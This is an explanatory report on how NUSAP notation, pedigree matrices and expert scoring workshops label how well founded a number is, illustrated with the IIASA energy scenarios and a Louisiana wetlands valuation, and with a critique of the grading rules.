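# Marking how well founded a number is: NUSAP, pedigree scores and IPCC confidence language

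## Why an error range does not show how well founded a number is

A quality label is a mark showing how well founded a number is, whereas an error range shows how far off the number might be. Researchers have developed several systems of quality labels since the 1980s, mostly for environmental policy, where governments often have to act on estimates of things nobody has measured. This report covers NUSAP, a notation for writing a quantity together with its uncertainties; pedigree matrices, tables that grew out of NUSAP and are used to score how somebody produced a number; and the fixed confidence and likelihood terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

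Suppose a table in a report gives a river's average flow last year as 40 cubic metres per second, plus or minus 10%, and its average flow in 2060 as 30 cubic metres per second, plus or minus 10%. Engineers took the first figure from a gauge that they read every day and check against a second instrument. A hydrologist supplied the second figure in a meeting because a model needed some value for 2060, and chose 10% because the other entries in the table used it. A reader who has only the table cannot tell which figure is better founded, and a calculation that uses both will treat them alike.

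### Precision, accuracy and ignorance

Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, use a marksman to explain what an error range leaves out. Shooting is precise if the shots land close together and accurate if they land near the bullseye. A marksman with a faulty sight can be very precise but not at all accurate, because every shot lands in the same wrong place.

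Each shot lands at a horizontal distance b + e from the bullseye, where b is the constant offset caused by the sight and e varies at random from shot to shot. Averaging n shots shrinks the typical size of the random part by a factor of √n but leaves b unchanged. More shooting therefore gives a narrower error range around the wrong point, and the spacing of the holes contains no information about b. On a rifle range this hardly matters, because anyone can look at the target. Scientists usually can't see the true value of what they are measuring, so although they can compute the scatter of their readings, they have to judge accuracy indirectly, from long experience of how a method behaves.

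Costanza and colleagues call the scatter the spread and the stand-in for accuracy the grade. The two vary independently. The faulty sight gives a small spread and a low grade. Someone who paces out a field gets its length only to within 10% or so, but there is little doubt that the pacing measured the length of the field, so the result has a wide spread and a high grade.

A statistician could reply that a proper error range should already allow for the faulty sight, so if the rifle might be off by ten centimetres, the range should be widened by ten centimetres. This works when somebody has a fair idea of how large the offset could be. For a guessed number, the width is also a guess, and expressing doubt about it within probability theory means putting a second probability distribution on top of the first. Costanza and colleagues object that such a second-order distribution is hard to interpret.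 That objection is not decisive, since one can average the two into a single, wider distribution. But a reader who sees plus or minus 50% still can't tell whether it comes from hundreds of measurements of a quantity that really does vary that much or from one person's doubts about a guess. The difference matters because a planner should prepare for variation in the first case, while in the second somebody should probably go and measure.

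Spread and grade rest on a division of uncertainty into three kinds: inexactness, unreliability and the border with ignorance. Inexactness is the familiar kind, which people express with error bars and significant digits. Unreliability concerns how far to trust the number, including its error bars. Engineers acknowledge it when they call a safety estimate conservative by some factor, as do risk analysts when they call a figure optimistic or pessimistic. The border with ignorance, the least intuitive of the three, concerns what a field does not yet know how to do. Funtowicz and Ravetz trace it by recording how people produced the number, because the method they used also shows which better methods they lacked. If they used a computer simulation, they had no established theory to derive the answer from, and if they took a value from a handbook, they had no experiment of their own.

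NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The last three entries cover separate kinds of uncertainty, with spread for inexactness, assessment for unreliability, and pedigree for the border with ignorance. *The NUSAP Categories*, a chapter of Funtowicz and Ravetz's book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), begins with the numeral, the most quantitative of the entries.

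### Why readers cannot judge for themselves

Silvio Funtowicz, who worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, were concerned with research for urgent decisions in which the facts are uncertain, values are disputed and the stakes are high. In the early 1990s they named this post-normal science, after "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving inside an accepted framework. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that post-normal science needs more than specialists checking each other's work, as they do in a normal field, and that the people affected by the decision should also help judge the evidence. Those people would find this hard without some indication of how well founded the evidence is.

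According to Costanza and colleagues, researchers who make a measurement usually have a good sense of its quality, at least informally. They know which methods are solid and which are makeshift. But when the number reaches other scientists or a policy audience, its new users presume it is good. It may come with an error range, but only the few specialists who remember how the measurement was made know its quality. Policy research makes this worse because it draws on many disciplines. A climate economist has to use figures from soil science and demography and, like the minister who reads the resulting report, cannot judge them as a specialist could.

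Costanza and colleagues think that explaining the doubts in prose, the obvious remedy, does not work. If an adviser spells out every doubt about a one-in-a-million accident risk, lay readers cannot get through the text. An adviser who omits the doubts or reduces them to a simple statistic risks being accused of false certainty. If the number later turns out to be bad, readers also lose faith in comparable numbers, including the good ones.

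The uncertainty that an error range leaves out may be larger than the uncertainty it includes. Costanza and colleagues quote the biostatistician John Bailar, who held that in assessing the health risks of chemicals, or human effects on global temperature, other uncertainties are much larger than random variability. Both his view and the claim about exported numbers are judgements by experienced practitioners, not survey findings. A well-documented case from the energy debates of the early 1980s gives better evidence of the process.

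### The IIASA energy scenarios

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. From 1973 its energy programme, led by the German physicist Wolf Häfele, studied how the world might move from fossil fuels to sources that would last. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part, at a cost of at least $6.5 million. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained two detailed scenarios for 1980 to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. Häfele presented several conclusions from them as robust, including that nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 in either scenario. That would have meant finishing a large new reactor every four to six days for fifty years.

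The scenarios used three computer models. The first projected demand for energy, the second looked for the cheapest way of meeting it, and the third worked out the consequences for the economy. The published diagram showed these results feeding back into the first model repeatedly until they were all consistent. The second model, MESSAGE, was a linear programme, which finds the cheapest mix of options within fixed limits, such as a ceiling on how much coal a region can mine in a year. A single run involved some 4,000 variables.

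Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models and became suspicious of them. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, reports a test that left out the models and needed only the input files and a pocket calculator. The test adds the energy source with the lowest assumed cost up to the assumed ceiling on its use, then the next cheapest up to its ceiling, and so on until supply meets the projected demand.

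The hand-drawn results fell almost exactly on the published ones. For the region that combined Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, the team had entered ceilings on domestic coal that rose from 550 gigawatt-years a year in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015. The high scenario's output for domestic coal was 550 in 1980 and 1,000 in 2015, and it matched the ceiling in the years between. For power plants the ceilings mostly came from a one-line formula,

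y(t) = γ · y(t−1) + g,

where y(t) is the capacity that industry can add in period t, g is the first batch, and γ is a growth factor greater than 1. If the first batch arrives in period t₀, the solution is y(t) = g · (γ^(t−t₀+1) − 1)/(γ − 1), which is exponential growth. The modeller picked γ, g and t₀. Keepin traced the rise of the fast breeder reactor, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns, to those choices.

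The team's own technical volume described some of the inputs as "guesstimates" and the cost data as highly judgmental, and it contained almost no explanation of how these figures were obtained. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), the journal version of the critique, concluded that several of the main results were input data that had passed through the models unchanged.

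Small differences between guesses also had large effects. The team assumed that a kilowatt-year of electricity would cost $136 from an ordinary reactor and $143 from a breeder, and held nearly all such costs fixed for fifty years. In the high scenario for Western Europe and Japan, the cheap uranium ran out in 2005. That raised the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor to $146, and the breeder, now 2% cheaper, expanded as fast as its ceiling allowed. Keepin pointed out that the real cost of electricity from both coal and nuclear plants had already more than doubled by 1982.

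The high and low scenarios were supposed to span the uncertainty, so the gap between them worked as a kind of error range. But the team used the same technology costs in both, which Keepin names as a main reason why the two had such similar structures. The matching 23% is therefore much less impressive than it looked, because the two results were not independent.

*Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983), a companion paper, describes how colleagues responded when Keepin showed them these findings. They said everybody in the field already knew the models did very little. Wynne, a sociologist of science, checked what the project had published about its models and what other experts believed about them, and found that both flatly contradicted this claim. The models had lent authority to the policy conclusions, while the modellers' biases passed straight through the analysis. If the colleagues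 were right about the insiders, this is a pure case of the export problem, because the people close to the work knew how weak the numbers were and the readers did not.

Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that they had never meant the models as forecasting tools. They said the models were used to keep a huge set of figures consistent, and that experts had worked carefully on the inputs beforehand. They also found a real error in Keepin's analysis. He had claimed that raising nuclear costs by 16% and the coal ceiling by 7% would eliminate nuclear power from the low scenario for the United States and Canada. But the 7% referred to the total over fifty years, and he had raised the ceiling for 2030 by almost 40%. When Häfele and Rogner reran the model with a true 7% increase, nuclear power remained in the scenario.

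By their own figures, a 16% change in one group of costs cut nuclear electricity in 2030 from 491 gigawatt-years to 160 and raised electricity from coal about sevenfold, so the model was still very sensitive to guesses about those costs. Some of the painstaking work surely took place, as the account of how the team built up the coal ceilings, region by region and harbour by harbour, is believable. But the published tables printed the painstaking numbers and the guesstimates in the same type, so a reader could not have told them apart.

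In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*, Schrattenholzer (1992), a member of the original team, found that the low scenario had closely matched the world's total energy use up to 1990, and that its later totals were well within the range of projections other analysts were making in 1992. But its figure for nuclear power in 2020 was at least three times the median of those projections, and the high scenario's figure was even further off. A poorly founded number can still turn out about right, as the total did, because a grade rates how a number was produced and can't show whether that particular number is accurate. In 1981, a grade could still have warned readers against treating the 23% as a finding.

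AI scenarios, which are dated narratives of how artificial intelligence might develop, often rest on models that combine measured trends with guessed parameters. Readers can give the guesses too much credence because they appear beside measurements. Could quality labels help readers tell the two apart?

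## Writing a quantity in NUSAP and calculating with its grade

NUSAP notation would show the difference between the two river flows. An engineer might write last year's flow as 40 m³/s ±10% [0.9] and the flow in 2060 as 30 m³/s ±10% [0.2]. The figure in square brackets is the grade, which runs from 0 to 1. It summarises the pedigree, a short row of scores for how the number was produced.

### The five entries

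The numeral is usually an ordinary number, but it can be a looser expression such as "a million". In its guide to NUSAP, PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, distinguishes this from a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. A pupil who adds 5 to 1,000,000 should answer 1,000,005, but if the million is an estimate of a city's population, that answer is nonsense, because nobody counted to the last person. Costanza and colleagues, who give this example, would write 1E6 + 5E0 = 1E6, where E6 means "times ten to the sixth power", so that nobody mistakes the zeros for counted digits. Funtowicz and Ravetz accept that the arithmetic of numerals may therefore be non-standard.

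The unit entry can include more than the unit's name. For money it should include the year of the prices, since a 1983 dollar bought nearly twice as much as a 2004 dollar. The wetlands table that Costanza and colleagues present as their model example omits the year from its unit column. They also distinguish kilowatts from gigawatts by more than the prefix, because in energy studies the two come from physical and accounting work at very different levels.

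People write the spread with a ± sign, as a percentage or as "a factor of". They get it from statistics, expert judgement, or running a model many times with varied inputs. The usual mistake is to give it too many digits. Writing ±47.5% implies that you know the size of your uncertainty to three figures, which almost nobody does. Costanza and colleagues round spreads to steps of 10%, apart from 25% and 75%, and drop digits from the numeral to match, so a value of $10.85 with a spread of ±10% becomes $10.

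Large percentages cause a different problem, because a spread of ±102% would include negative values, which are impossible for a catch of shrimp. The top of the range is twice the bottom at ±33%, three times at ±50% and five times at ±67%. Above ±67%, Costanza and colleagues recommend writing a factor, such as F10, which means that the top of the range is ten times the bottom. Many readers would take "within a factor of 10" to mean up to ten times too high or too low, which would make the top a hundred times the bottom, so a labeller should say which is meant.

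PBL's examples of the assessment entry include the significance level of a statistical test and the systematic error that physicists sometimes give as a second ± term after the random one. Physicists estimate the systematic error from the history of similar measurements, which PBL warns they can do well only in retrospect. Costanza and colleagues put the grade in the assessment entry and calculate it from the pedigree.

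### From pedigree to grade

To score a pedigree, somebody compares the way a number was produced with the descriptions in a pedigree matrix. The 1992 matrix has three columns:

| Score | Theoretical: quality of model | Empirical: quality of data | Social: degree of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory; many validation tests; causal mechanisms understood | Experimental data; statistically valid samples; controlled experiments | Total; all but cranks |
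| 3 | Theoretical model; few validation tests; causal mechanisms hypothesised | Historical or field data; some direct measurements; uncontrolled experiments | High; all but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model; engineering approximations; causal mechanisms approximated | Calculated data; indirect measurements; handbook estimates | Medium; competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing; simple correlations; no causal mechanisms | Educated guesses; very indirect approximations; rules of thumb | Low; embryonic field |
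| 0 | Definitions or assertions | Pure guesses | None |

The grade is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum:

grade = (theoretical + empirical + social) / 12,

rounded to one digit. For a matrix with n columns scored from 0 to 4, the divisor is 4n. PBL uses the same formula and calls the result strength. Other authors have since written matrices with different columns for other kinds of number, and some convert the scores into error ranges.

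Costanza and colleagues include the social column because a result with good theory and good data behind it is still doubtful until other specialists have tried to find fault with it. A weakness of the column is that if everyone in a field uses the same faulty method, they will accept one another's results and the score will be high.

The worked example is a forecast by the World Resources Institute, an American environmental research organisation, that the greenhouse effect would warm the earth by between 1.6 and 4.5 degrees over the next 40 years. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had criticised it in 1987. The middle of that range is about 3, and 3 ±50% runs from 1.5 to 4.5, which is close enough. For the pedigree, Costanza and colleagues decided that climate science had no effective theory of how carbon dioxide affects temperature, only computational models (2). The data fed into the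 models were better than educated guesses but came mostly from calculation (2). Acceptance was medium (2), because Maddox had attacked the policy conclusions more than the number. The grade is therefore 6/12, and the full expression is

3 °C ±50% [0.5].

The spread and the grade both come to a half by coincidence. The scores are open to argument. Scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air directly since 1958, so someone else might have given the data a 3, which would raise the grade to 0.6.

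Costanza and colleagues say that a numeral and a grade, here (3, 0.5), are enough for many policymakers. The pair works for a column of similar quantities in the same unit. It seems inadequate for a single forecast, since anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about the 4.5. An author with more room can add the pedigree in curly brackets, as in 5 g/s ±2 [0.6] {2,3,2}.

In *Indicators*, Funtowicz and Ravetz labelled the same forecast differently. Their matrix had four columns because it separated peers' acceptance of a result from consensus within the field. They gave the forecast a 3 for acceptance and a 1 for consensus, since they thought the field was still embryonic. The pedigree was (2,2,3,1), which totals 8 out of 16, so the formula would again give 0.5. But they wrote "Low" in the assessment entry, because they were judging how much the number would help someone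 make a decision. They thought it would help very little, however exact it became, while so little was known about the policy options.

A reader who sees only "Low" can't tell whether the number is badly founded or just not very useful. The 1992 practice of calculating the grade from the pedigree avoids this confusion. It also makes the grade a better label, because a number's origins stay the same even when a different question makes it more or less useful.

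### Arithmetic with spreads and grades

Most numbers in a policy report are calculated from other numbers, so the label on a result has to come from the labels on its inputs. Costanza and colleagues offer rules for this, which they call a first sketch.

For a sum or a difference, the absolute spreads add, so (100 ±3) + (100 ±4) = 200 ±7. For a product or a quotient, the percentage spreads add. If the errors are independent, a statistician would usually take the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which gives only ±5 for the sum above because such errors partly cancel. Costanza and colleagues considered that rule but left it out to keep the arithmetic simple.

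The grade of a sum is the average of the grades, weighted by the size of the terms. If E has grade e and F has grade f, then

grade of E + F = (E·e + F·f) / (E + F).

A difference gets the same weighted average unless the two numbers are nearly equal. For example, 95 ±1 minus 92 ±1 is 3 ±2. Each input has an uncertainty of about 1%, but the result has an uncertainty of 67%, so keeping the same grade would be odd. The rule adjusts the grade using r, the ratio of the difference to the average spread of the two inputs. If r is above 5, the grade does not change, and if r is below 2, it falls by half. In between, it falls by 50% × (5 − r)/3. In this example r is 3, so the grade falls by a third, such as from 0.6 to 0.4.

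The breeder reactor's cost advantage in the IIASA energy model, $146 minus $143, was such a difference. If each cost had a spread of only ±10%, the difference was $3 ± $29, too uncertain to show which reactor was cheaper. Costanza and colleagues suspect that a class of accepted computations has this weakness, especially those that invert matrices, which involves many sums and differences of long products.

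A product has the grade of its worst factor, on the principle of the weakest link. The same goes for a quotient.

Only the last rule can raise a grade above those of all the inputs. When two independent procedures give nearly the same answer, they are unlikely to have arrived at the same wrong value, so the agreement is evidence for both. The increase uses the same thresholds as the reduction for differences, and reaches 50% when r is below 2.

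### The Louisiana wetlands

In the 1980s Louisiana was losing about 50 square miles of coastal wetland a year. *Valuation and Management of Wetland Ecosystems* (Costanza, Farber and Maxwell, 1989) used two methods to estimate the value of a year's loss at between $77 million and $544 million.

One method lists the benefits of wetlands and estimates what people would be willing to pay for each. For fishing, the researchers estimated how much the catch depends on the area of marsh, and tried to separate this from the effect of more boats going out. They estimated the value of recreation mainly from what visitors spent to get there, and the value of storm protection from how expected property damage falls with distance from the coast. They could not estimate option value (what people would pay to keep the chance of using the wetlands later) or existence value (what people would pay just to know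 that the wetlands are there), so the table of results has question marks in those cells.

The other method, energy analysis, compares the plant matter that wetlands produce with what the open water beside them produces, and values the difference at the cost of replacing its energy with fossil fuel. This doesn't require listing the wetlands' benefits, but it overestimates their value if some of that plant matter is of no use to anyone.

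Costanza and colleagues relabelled these results in 1992, with values in dollars per acre per year except in the last two rows:

| Element | Value | Spread | Pedigree | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 10 | ±10% | (3,3,3) | 0.7 |
| Menhaden (an oily fish) | 6 | ±20% | (2,2,2) | 0.5 |
| Oysters | 8 | ±30% | (2,3,2) | 0.6 |
| Blue crab | 1 | ±40% | (3,2,3) | 0.6 |
| Sum: commercial fishing | 25 | ±20% | | 0.6 |
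| Trapping | 12 | ±30% | (2,2,2) | 0.5 |
| Recreation | 3 | ±10% | (3,4,3) | 0.8 |
| Storm protection | 130 | ±20% | (2,3,2) | 0.6 |
| Subtotal | 170 | ±20% | | 0.6 |
| Option and existence value | 500 | ±50% | (1,0,1) | 0.2 |
| Total willingness to pay | 700 | ±40% | | 0.3 |
| Energy analysis | 700 | ±25% | (3,2,1) | 0.5 |
| Average of the two methods | 700 | ±30% | | 0.6 |
| Discount rate | 5% a year | ±50% | (1,3,1) | 0.4 |
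| Present value | $15,000 an acre | ±80% | | 0.4 |

The grade for commercial fishing is (10 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6)/25, or 0.6. The grade for total willingness to pay is (170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2)/670, or 0.3. The grade for the average of the two methods starts at 0.4, halfway between 0.3 and 0.5, and the rule for agreement raises it by half to 0.6. An annual value is converted to a present value by dividing it by the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less. This gives 700/0.05 = $14,000 an acre, which the table lists as 15,000. The grade falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the grade of the discount rate.

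The table contains some errors. Shrimp has 9 points out of 12, which is 0.75, but its grade appears as 0.6 in the paper's text and 0.7 in its table. Blue crab has 8 out of 12, so its grade should be 0.7. These errors don't change the totals, but they are as large as many of the differences between grades. The shrimp estimate also got a 3 for its model, although it came from a regression and the matrix lists statistical processing under 1.

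The relabelling does improve on the original table, whose entries ran to four or five digits and had no room for a number as rough as the $500. With NUSAP, the table can include that value and mark it as rough, whereas a reader might have counted a missing value as zero. The relabelling also draws attention to the discount rate, which Costanza, Farber and Maxwell had already named as the factor that makes the most difference. But a low grade normally suggests that somebody should collect better data, and people disagree about discount rates partly because they disagree about how much the future should count, which more data won't settle.

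### Testing the rules

The 0.6 for the average of the two methods depends on the $500, an estimate with an empirical score of 0. Without it, the two methods give $170 and $700, the ratio r is just above 5, and the methods no longer agree. Costanza and colleagues took the $500 from studies of other areas and do not show how. They added it after the energy estimate was published, so a reader cannot rule out that the energy estimate influenced the guess.

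The test was also very easy to pass. If the spread stays at ±50%, any guess between about $210 and $1,480 an acre would have raised the grade by the full 50%. Even a guess of a million dollars an acre would have raised it by 17%, because the spread grows with the guess.

In 1989, by contrast, the researchers used the same two methods as the lower and upper ends of a range, because willingness to pay left out some benefits and energy analysis probably counted too much. Their best estimate was $169 to $509 an acre per year. After the relabelling the estimate was $700 ±30%, or $490 to $910, which hardly overlaps with the earlier range. Two methods with errors in opposite directions can give bounds on the true value, but their agreement is very weak evidence once somebody has filled the gap between them with a guess.

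The thresholds are too loose even for two solid measurements. The ranges 100 ±5 and 120 ±5 do not overlap, and most people would conclude that at least one is wrong. But r is 4, so the rule as printed raises the grade from 0.6 to 0.7. Costanza and colleagues do say that somebody has to judge whether the two values are nearly equal, and a sensible user would decide that these are not and would not apply the rule.

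Shared inputs, like those behind the matching 23% for nuclear power in the two IIASA scenarios, are harder to notice. The wetlands table can produce the same effect if one changes the order of the steps. Dividing each annual value by the discount rate before comparing them gives two present values with grades of 0.3 and 0.4. They agree, so the average grade of 0.35 goes up by half to 0.5, whereas the original order gave 0.4. But both present values use the same discount rate, so their agreement adds no information about it.

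A flaw in the rule for sums lets an author raise the grade by leaving out the worst-founded term. Total willingness to pay has a grade of 0.3 with option and existence value included, while the subtotal without it has 0.6, so the omission doubles the grade even though the sum is then incomplete. Entering a low guess for the term has almost the same effect. Adding 50 with a grade of 0.1 to 1,000 with a grade of 0.9 gives 1,050 with a grade of 0.9. This is harmless if the small term really is small, but the only evidence of that is the guess itself. If the small term's true value is 1,000, the sum is too low by nearly half and should have had a grade of 0.5.

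The spreads on large terms also need checking. Storm protection makes up three quarters of the subtotal, so the subtotal's ±20% comes mostly from that term. *The Value of Coastal Wetlands for Hurricane Protection* (Costanza, Pérez-Maqueo and colleagues, 2008) later compared the damage from 34 hurricanes with wind speed and the area of marsh in each storm's path. It found that one more hectare of marsh in Louisiana prevents $126 of damage a year, or about $51 an acre in 2004 dollars. This is compatible with the earlier $128, since an extra acre is worth much less than an average one in a state with so much marsh. The width of the paper's ranges is more informative. For Hurricane Katrina, the 95% range for the damage that a hectare prevented ran from $1,847 to $8,429, so the top is more than four times the bottom, compared with one and a half times for ±20%. The earlier spread was probably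 too narrow, and a grade of 0.6 would not have made many readers suspect it.

For anyone who works with long chains of estimates, the most serious problem is with products. Six factors with a grade of 0.5 give a product with a grade of 0.5, although it is surely less well founded than any one of them. Improving five of the factors to 0.9 would not change the product's grade. The spread does grow, to ±60% if each factor has ±10%, but this helps only if the spreads are well founded. Multiplying the grades would give 0.5⁶, or about 0.02, which treats them as probabilities and grades the product almost as low as a bare assertion. There is no obvious formula in between, because nobody has established what a grade of 0.5 measures.

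Even the spread rule fails for products and quotients when the inputs are very uncertain. The present value of the wetlands has a spread of ±80%, or $3,000 to $27,000 an acre. Dividing the lowest annual value by the highest discount rate, and the highest annual value by the lowest rate, gives a range of about $6,500 to $36,400. By the authors' advice on large percentages, the spread should have been written as a factor, and F6 would have been about right.

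Some of this trouble comes from averaging the pedigree scores. The scores are ranks, so the step from a pure guess to an educated guess may not be as large as the step from field data to controlled experiments. Averaging also lets a strong score offset a weak one. The menhaden estimate, scored (2,2,2), and the energy analysis, scored (3,2,1), both get 0.5, though Costanza and colleagues themselves call the link between energy and economic value controversial.

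They were aware of the danger and describe the grade as "a simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity", useful only if nobody builds elaborate mathematics on it. They also expected that long chains of operations might need special rules. They offered to change the details if the rules proved too harsh, but judging by their own example, the rules are more often too lenient.

Carrying the pedigree itself through the calculation is safer. The *Data Quality Pedigree Calculator*, a spreadsheet program published with a paper by Ellis and colleagues in 2000, works out pedigrees for calculated quantities. Someone working by hand can write the pedigree of the weakest large input next to the result. For the total willingness to pay, that means writing {1,0,1} after the $700 and noting that $500 of it is a guess.

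## Building a pedigree matrix and scoring it with experts

A pedigree such as {1,0,1} is useful only if the matrix suits the number and the scorers understand how the number was produced. The 1992 matrix was meant for research results, but many numbers in policy reports are not research results. For example, its social column makes little sense for the amount of paint sold in the Netherlands in a year, because there are no competing schools of thought about paint sales.

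Much of the work on other matrices took place in the Netherlands, where the quality of official numbers had become a public issue. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005) recount in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* that in 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, an employee of the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, accused the institute of deceiving the public. He said its studies relied on poorly validated computer models and hardly any measurements, which started a long debate about the use of models. In the following years, PBL, then part of the institute, and researchers at Utrecht University tried pedigree scoring on several official calculations.

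### Choosing the criteria

One way to choose criteria is to ask how the number could be wrong in ways that its error range doesn't show. An emission figure could be wrong because somebody measured the wrong thing, made too few observations, processed them badly or never checked the result. PBL's matrix for emission data has a column for each of these problems. The proxy column rates how close the measured quantity is to the one people want to know. Paint sales, for example, are an imperfect proxy for paint use because some of the paint sold is never used.

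The theory column in the table below was added because the theory of how energy systems develop was still immature and the emission matrix had no place to record that. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) used the column in *Uncertainty management in complex models* to score the inputs of TIMER, a Dutch energy model that had helped to produce emission scenarios for the IPCC.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Theory | Method | Validation |
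|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample, measured directly | Well established | Best available practice | Checked against independent measurements of the same variable |
| 3 | Good fit | Small sample, measured directly | Accepted but partial | Reliable and commonly accepted | Checked against independent measurements of a closely related variable |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Partial, with limited consensus | Acceptable, with limited consensus | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
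| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

Descriptions work best when each sets a single condition. In PBL's fuller wording, a 4 for validation requires independent measurements of the same variable over a long period, and a 3 requires measurements of a related variable over a shorter period. A number checked against only two years of measurements of the same variable fits neither score. The shorter wording in the table avoids this problem. Even so, no description can cover everything an expert might reasonably consider, and Kloprogge and colleagues advise scorers to treat the descriptions as guidance. A scorer who cannot decide between two neighbouring scores could write a range, such as 1–2.

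A criterion can be worth including even if all the numbers score about the same on it. The TIMER inputs all tended to score low on validation, as one would expect in a model of the future, so that criterion was little help in ranking them. A reader of the scenario would still want to know that hardly anyone had been able to check its inputs.

All five columns concern the technical basis of a number, so a study can score well on them and still answer a question that the people affected by it would not have asked. Research on a waste incinerator, for example, might use excellent methods but leave out the health effect that worries the neighbours most. PBL's *Toolcatalogus* describes an extension by Serafín Corral Quintana, whose 2000 doctoral thesis added criteria for how institutions use knowledge, such as whether outsiders can access it and whether non-specialists accept it.

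### A matrix for assumptions

Many of the weakest parts of a calculation are not numbers at all. An official Dutch forecast of deaths and hospital admissions from ozone, a component of smog, assumed that the background concentration of ozone around the world would stay constant for thirty years. It also assumed that the worst weather for smog today would still be the worst in future. It makes little sense to ask how large a sample somebody used for an assumption like that, so Kloprogge and colleagues wrote a separate matrix. The version below uses the five-point scale from PBL's catalogue of methods, which leaves scores 3 and 1 without descriptions:

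| Criterion | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of time, money and other limits | Hardly affected the choice | Moderately affected it | Without them, the analyst would have assumed something quite different |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Acceptable | Fictitious or speculative |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | A few alternatives | Many alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Several would | Few would |
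| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Several would | Few would |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Hardly sensitive | Moderately sensitive | Sensitive |

Scorers also estimate how much the assumption influences the final result, but this stays out of the average.

A low score means that the analyst's preferences could easily have affected the assumption. Those preferences may be political, but they may also come from training, as when an economist and an engineer simplify the same problem differently, or from the need to meet a deadline. The scores cannot show whether a preference did affect the choice. Kloprogge and colleagues think nobody could find out, since analysts are unaware of some of the influences on them.

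Choice space seems the most doubtful of the six criteria. An assumption may have hardly any alternatives because the subject is well understood or because nobody has thought about it much, and it scores 4 in both cases. The scores for plausibility and agreement among peers should help identify some of the poorly founded assumptions, but in a very new field the few people who work on a question may agree only because they all started from the same guess.

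Agreement among peers measures how many specialists would make the same assumption, but it is also easy to misread as a measure of controversy. An assumption that most specialists would make scores high even when a minority strongly objects. The score can be low without any controversy if the analyst made a choice that everybody else would have avoided.

Scorers found agreement among stakeholders the hardest criterion to judge. Some had no idea what to write, and others said it depended on which stakeholders one had in mind. Inviting the stakeholders could solve this, but many would struggle to score a technical assumption. Kloprogge and colleagues pass on a suggestion that stakeholders could choose an expert they trust to take part for them. The suggestion came from a workshop, described by Craye, van der Sluijs and Funtowicz in 2005, that used pedigree scoring to assess studies of waste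 incineration and health.

Assumptions have to be identified before they can be scored. To do this, Kloprogge and colleagues reconstructed two calculations from the Dutch government's environmental forecasts by reading the background reports and interviewing the analysts. For a forecast of how climate change would alter the length of the growing season, they listed 19 assumptions. Experts at a workshop revised the list and extended it to 23. One of their additions was that the models left out institutions, an omission that is easy to miss because no analyst had to choose a value for it.

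### Running the scoring

For numbers that only a few people know well, interviews may be enough. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, describe interviews about the Dutch estimate of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), the solvent fumes that paint gives off. The interviewer began by warning the expert about common biases, such as overconfidence. They then talked freely about what was strong and weak in the basis of each number before scoring it on one criterion at a time. Some of the results were:

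| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Sales of industrial paint | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Thinner added to industrial paint | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| VOC content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The sales and import figures came from statistics, and the figures for thinner were expert guesses, so the grades separate the two groups as they should. The interviews also brought up five disputable assumptions, 15 sources of error and four possible sources of bias in people's motives. That list is probably more useful than the grades to whoever has to improve the estimate.

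A workshop can draw on more people and lets them correct one another. The TIMER workshop took place over two days in June 2001 and went as follows:

1. The organisers shortened the list. TIMER has about 300 input variables. They kept those that a sensitivity analysis had picked out, plus those that one of the modellers had named as key uncertainties, which left 39.
2. They grouped similar parameters into 18 clusters and prepared a scoring card for each cluster, with definitions, some background and spaces for the scores.
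3. Nineteen experts on energy economics, energy systems and uncertainty heard some introductory lectures and then split into three groups of about six, each with a balanced mix of expertise.
4. In each group, a moderator led a discussion of one card at a time. The participants talked about the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence for each parameter, with the five criteria as a guide.
5. Each participant then filled in the card individually. They also rated how far the parameter's value depended on the preferences, optimism or political aims of whoever had estimated it.
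6. Everyone met again to discuss how the method had worked. Afterwards the organisers analysed the three groups' cards separately, so that they could see whether the groups differed.

No one asked a group to agree on a score. The organisers saw disagreement between experts as part of the uncertainty they were trying to describe, and a consensus score would have hidden it.

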